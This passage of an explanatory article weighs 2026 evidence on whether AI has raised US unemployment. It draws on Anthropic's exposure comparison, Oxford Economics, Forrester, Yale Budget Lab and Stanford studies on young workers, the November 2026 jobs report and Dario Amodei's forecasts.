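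In March 2026 Anthropic published a detailed version of this method by two of its economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. They started from O\*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up about 800 occupations. An earlier study had scored each task 1 if a language model alone could double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model needed extra software, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory then checked which feasible tasks people were using Claude for at work. A task counted in full if Claude did it automatically, and by half if Claude only helped. Each occupation's score was the average for its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

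Computer programmers scored highest, with 75% of their work covered. Cooks, bartenders and others, together 30% of workers, scored zero. AI could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but Claude covered only 33%. The measure leaves out work that people do with other companies' models, so actual AI use was probably higher.

The two economists compared unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those who scored zero:

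*Effect of AI = change in unemployment among the most exposed − change in unemployment among the unexposed*

The unemployment figures come from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) describes the survey. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, unemployment had risen slightly more among workers exposed to AI, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

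The economists estimate that their test can detect a difference of about one percentage point. In a labour force of 170.7 million, one percent of the most exposed quarter of workers is about 430,000 people, so AI could have put a few hundred thousand people out of work without the test detecting it. But AI could hardly have been the main cause of job losses nationally. US employers laid off or dismissed 1.9 million people in March 2026. If AI caused half of losses at that rate, all in the most exposed jobs, and each person needed three months to find new work, about 2.9 million additional workers in those jobs would be unemployed at any one time, nearly 7% of the group.

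The comparison has a weakness because the two groups differ in much more than their exposure to AI. The exposed workers earn 47% more on average and are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. EIG's *AI and Jobs* (August 2025) found that unemployment was rising among the most exposed workers but even faster among the least exposed, 70% of whom were men. A slump in manual work could produce that pattern and hide a real effect of AI on office jobs.

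### The first studies of 2026

Oxford Economics used a different test on 7 January, two weeks before Amodei spoke at Davos. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker would be growing faster. Productivity growth had instead slowed, according to *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The consultancy also noted that employers had blamed market and economic conditions for 245,000 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, more than four times as many as they blamed on AI.

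Productivity data are a good test for mass replacement but a poor one for smaller job losses, because removing 55,000 of about 135 million private-sector jobs without losing any output would raise output per worker by only 0.04%. Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) accepted that anecdotes pointed to losses in vulnerable industries. The briefing's best-known charge is that companies present ordinary layoffs as progress with AI, but the consultancy said only that it "suspect[ed]" this.

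*AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, published the same month by the research and advisory firm Forrester, reported that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs had no mature, vetted application ready to fill the roles. J. P. Gownder, a Forrester analyst, said that when he asked whether such an application existed, the answer was no "nine out of 10 times", according to IBTimes UK's *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs*.

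Gownder's figure is a rough estimate from conversations with companies, and Forrester sells advice on using AI. If he is right, software had rarely taken over the work by the time people left. Forrester treats this as AI washing, but companies may have made some of the cuts in anticipation of what AI would do, in which case AI still caused them. To show AI washing, Forrester would also need evidence that a company would have made the same cuts anyway, such as a savings target set before its AI plans.

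Forrester forecast that AI and automation would eliminate 10.4 million US jobs by 2030, about 6% of the total, and called this modest. Its estimate for generative AI alone had risen from 2.4 million in 2023 to 5.17 million, Channel Dive reported.

Economists at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracked the share of Americans working in each occupation. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* explained that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk. The mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT appeared, but not fast enough to suggest a major shift. Rogelberg's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (2 February 2026) reported that people from highly exposed jobs had not begun to spend longer out of work.

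Yale's figures would look the same whether AI had caused all of Amazon's 30,000 job cuts or none. Those jobs equal about one in 5,700 members of the US labour force, and some of them were abroad. Rogelberg therefore stretched the evidence in thinking that the study lent some support to Amazon's denial that AI was behind the layoffs.

Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, said only that she saw no major effects "at this exact moment". She blamed the weak job market on tariffs, lower immigration, interest rates and the after-effects of pandemic hiring. She thought the next big test would be a recession, because companies under pressure have more reason to automate. She cited British mill owners, who rushed to buy power looms when the Napoleonic Wars restricted trade.

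As of June, the lab's researchers had still found no link between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. They did find that AI's effect after its launch was somewhat sharper than that of computers or the internet. Study co-author Molly Kinder expects a long and difficult "messy middle" to follow, she told Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI* that month.

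### McCrory's update in July

In July, McCrory repeated Anthropic's comparison with newer data and again found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks Claude often automates. Lichtenberg (2026) adds in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* that there were about as many vacancies as unemployed people. Layoffs were no higher than before the pandemic, according to a summary of McCrory's essay in Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026).

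McCrory attributed this to AI's abilities being "stubbornly jagged", very good at some tasks and unreliable at others. Claude did not handle every task in any O\*NET occupation, and people with more expertise got better results from it. This is a good reason to think that companies still need people, but not that they need as many. If AI does half the work of ten analysts, five can do the rest, unless the company finds more analysis to do.

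Anthropic sells AI and benefits if the public believes AI has not caused job losses. But McCrory was also contradicting his own chief executive, and the Yale researchers, who don't work for an AI company, had reached much the same result.

The productivity evidence had moved a little against Oxford Economics' January argument. McCrory put growth in output per worker at 2.0% a year from early 2022 to early 2026, compared with 1.6% before the pandemic, with faster growth in industries that used more AI. But that period began before ChatGPT existed, and total factor productivity, which also accounts for investment in equipment, had improved less. Oxford Economics had changed its emphasis too. Its *US AI tracker* (2026) reported in late May that the effects of AI were "building" but still mostly muted. More than two-thirds of the companies using AI used it for only a few business functions.

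### Young workers and slower hiring

The strongest sign that AI is affecting employment is among people aged 22 to 25. In 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, using records from the payroll company ADP, found that this group's employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 6% to 16%. They thought slower hiring explained more of the fall than layoffs did.

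Massenkoff and McCrory saw a similar pattern in the household survey. After ChatGPT's release, the rate at which young people started jobs in the most exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. The result was only just statistically significant, and they found no such drop among workers over 25. The young people who didn't start these jobs might have stayed in their existing ones, taken different ones or gone back to university.

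Experienced workers in the same occupations seem to have fared better. GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026) reported in August that the Stanford team, using payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, had found employment about 6% higher than in late 2022, even in the most exposed occupations. Payroll records don't show who is looking for work, so they are indirect evidence about unemployment. Employers may have kept or added experienced staff while hiring fewer beginners.

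The slowdown may extend beyond young workers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (16 July 2026), Ahn and Carollo found that the rates at which workers found jobs and moved between them fell more for those with high exposure to AI than for others. These highly exposed workers also changed what they did within their jobs more often. This would fit companies reorganising work around AI and hiring less, rather than dismissing large numbers of people.

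The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier. AI is one of several possible reasons. Oxford Economics had blamed a weak economy and a glut of graduates, noting that 35% of Americans aged 22 to 27 had a university education by 2019. But a glut that already existed in 2019 can't by itself explain a rise that came after 2022. McCrory also mentioned tighter monetary policy, remote work and the slowdown after the pandemic, and found their effects hard to separate from those of AI.

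Hiring can weaken without any rise in unemployment if layoffs fall as well. Ignoring people who enter or leave the workforce, the rate settles at:

*Unemployment rate = monthly chance of losing a job ÷ (monthly chance of losing a job + monthly chance of finding one)*

If 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and 24% of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles at 4%. It also settles at 4% if only 0.83% of workers lose their jobs each month and 20% of the unemployed find one. In the second case, workers' jobs are safer, but unemployed people search for longer.

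### The figures for November 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Unemployment still fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, its lowest since January 2025 (Inquisitr, *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%*, 2026). It had been 4.4% in December 2025, the last Bureau of Labor Statistics figure before Amodei's warning.

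| Change in jobs | October 2026 (first estimate) | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All employers | +165,000 | −6,000 |
| Private employers | +159,000 | +6,000 |
| Government | +6,000 | −12,000 |
| Health care | +42,000 | +17,000 |
| Manufacturing | +19,000 | +13,000 |
| Construction | −3,000 | +8,000 |
| Leisure and hospitality | −13,000 | −31,000 |

The loss of 6,000 jobs is not evidence that AI affected employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it is about 122,000 or more. Private employers added jobs, and the big losses were in leisure and hospitality, which employs many of the cooks and bartenders who have no exposure to AI. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturing grow.

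The fall in unemployment was also weak evidence of a better job market, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. If they had all stayed and looked for work, the rate would have remained at 4.1%. The labour force had shrunk by a million over the year. Even if all of those people were counted as unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6%, still far below 10%.

Economists disagreed about the report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" because most people who wanted work already had it. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and said the country was stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation. Andrew Husby of the bank BNP Paribas came closest to Munster's picture of leaner companies. He said that job growth was now slow and that productivity growth was making up more of the difference. But AI is only one possible reason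 for slow job growth. Inflation was 3.7%, and the Federal Reserve was widely expected to raise interest rates for the second time since September, which tends to discourage hiring.

Job figures for office industries are mixed. In January David Mericle, an economist at Goldman Sachs, predicted that net job losses in the most exposed industries would "increase meaningfully" during 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*). The information industry, which includes publishing and telecommunications, lost 33,000 jobs between August and October. But professional and business services added 269,000 in the year to October, and the category that covers companies' head offices added 9,000 in October. If AI were reducing staff at most companies, head offices would be among the first to shrink.

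### Job losses that national figures miss

Even a very large layoff is too small to see in national employment statistics. Employers publicly blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026. If everyone affected by those cuts were still looking for work in November, they would account for less than 0.1 percentage points of the unemployment rate. The household survey cannot reliably detect a monthly change in employment smaller than about 650,000.

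Employment at large companies may also be following a different trend from the rest of the economy. S&P Global found that 83% of the 1,200 large companies in its index had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. Munster was therefore right that many big companies were becoming leaner. But S&P Global thought that the reductions were too widespread for AI alone to explain and that other factors were at least as important in many cases.

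Slower hiring is also hard to see because the exposure method sorts unemployed people by their last job, and a graduate who has never worked doesn't have one. In October about 778,000 of the 7.1 million unemployed, or 11%, were new entrants to the workforce. Others might give up looking and drop out of the figures. Employers can also cut hours instead of jobs. The number of people working part-time because of slack work or business conditions rose by 356,000 in October, though this may have had nothing to do with AI.

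Cuts made to pay for AI are harder still to identify, because the people who lose their jobs may not do work that AI can do. A company that dismisses event planners and recruiters to buy chips adds to unemployment in both exposed and unexposed occupations. The comparison between the two groups could then show no effect, even though AI spending caused all the losses. The same money also creates jobs in construction and at computer equipment makers, so total national employment may not fall.

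Better data would match each company's payroll with the dates it introduced AI tools, and record vacancies it chose not to fill. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) called for companies, including itself, to report how they use AI and how it affects their workforces. It warned that unemployment could look normal, at 5%, while jobs were changing faster than workers could adapt.

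### Amodei's forecast since Davos

Amodei published a long essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", three days after Munster's post. He called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and argued that it could leave a lasting group of people who are unemployed or very badly paid. He also thought AI far more powerful than today's could arrive within one or two years.

In the essay, Amodei also responded to the objection that companies adopt new technology slowly. He agreed that this allows more time, which is why his forecast for entry-level office jobs covered one to five years, according to saanyaojha in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*. But he expected start-ups to replace established companies that hesitated. If he is right, some of the job losses will look like the result of ordinary business failures, and executives won't have to decide whether to mention AI when they explain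 them.

Amodei based his more hopeful remarks of 5 May on the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century economist, noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found new uses for the cheaper power. Amodei applied the idea to office work, arguing that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*).

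Whether lawyers keep their jobs depends on demand. When each lawyer can do ten times as much, the profession needs as many lawyers as before only if clients want ten times as much legal work. If demand quadruples, four in ten lawyers are enough. Amodei said that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption". He said that getting more done with the same resources "requires creativity".

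In June, Amodei gave more weight to the risk again, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was a "decent possibility" that AI would cause significant, lasting job losses despite everyone's efforts. He denied wanting to be a "prophet of doom" and said he had warned governments and companies so that they could prepare. He proposed insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work and tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would add long-term support such as a universal basic income.

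Anthropic's framework, released with that essay, set out responses for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and unprecedented levels beyond that. At 10%, it proposed expanding unemployment insurance and considering rules to slow the pace at which companies replace people. The unemployment rate in November was 4.0%, below the mildest of these scenarios.

The low unemployment rate doesn't refute Amodei's May 2025 forecast that unemployment would reach 10% to 20% sometime between mid-2026 and mid-2030. Only about an eighth of that period had passed by December 2026. The low rate does count against a jump at the start of the period, and it makes a sudden rise in the next few months look less likely. Amodei's Davos remark had no deadline, so no single month's figure could prove it wrong. McCrory made a prediction that is easier to check, writing in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to make unemployment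 "noticeably higher a year from now".

For unemployment to reach 10%, about 10 million more people would have to be unemployed, which is close to the number of jobs Forrester expects AI and automation to eliminate by 2030. Forrester and Amodei may therefore disagree less about how many jobs will be lost than about how quickly the people who lose them will find new ones. A recession unrelated to AI could also push unemployment to 10%. Amodei's Davos warning would come true as he stated it only if the economy kept growing fast while unemployment rose. AI would be the likely cause only if unemployment rose much more steeply in occupations exposed to AI than in others.
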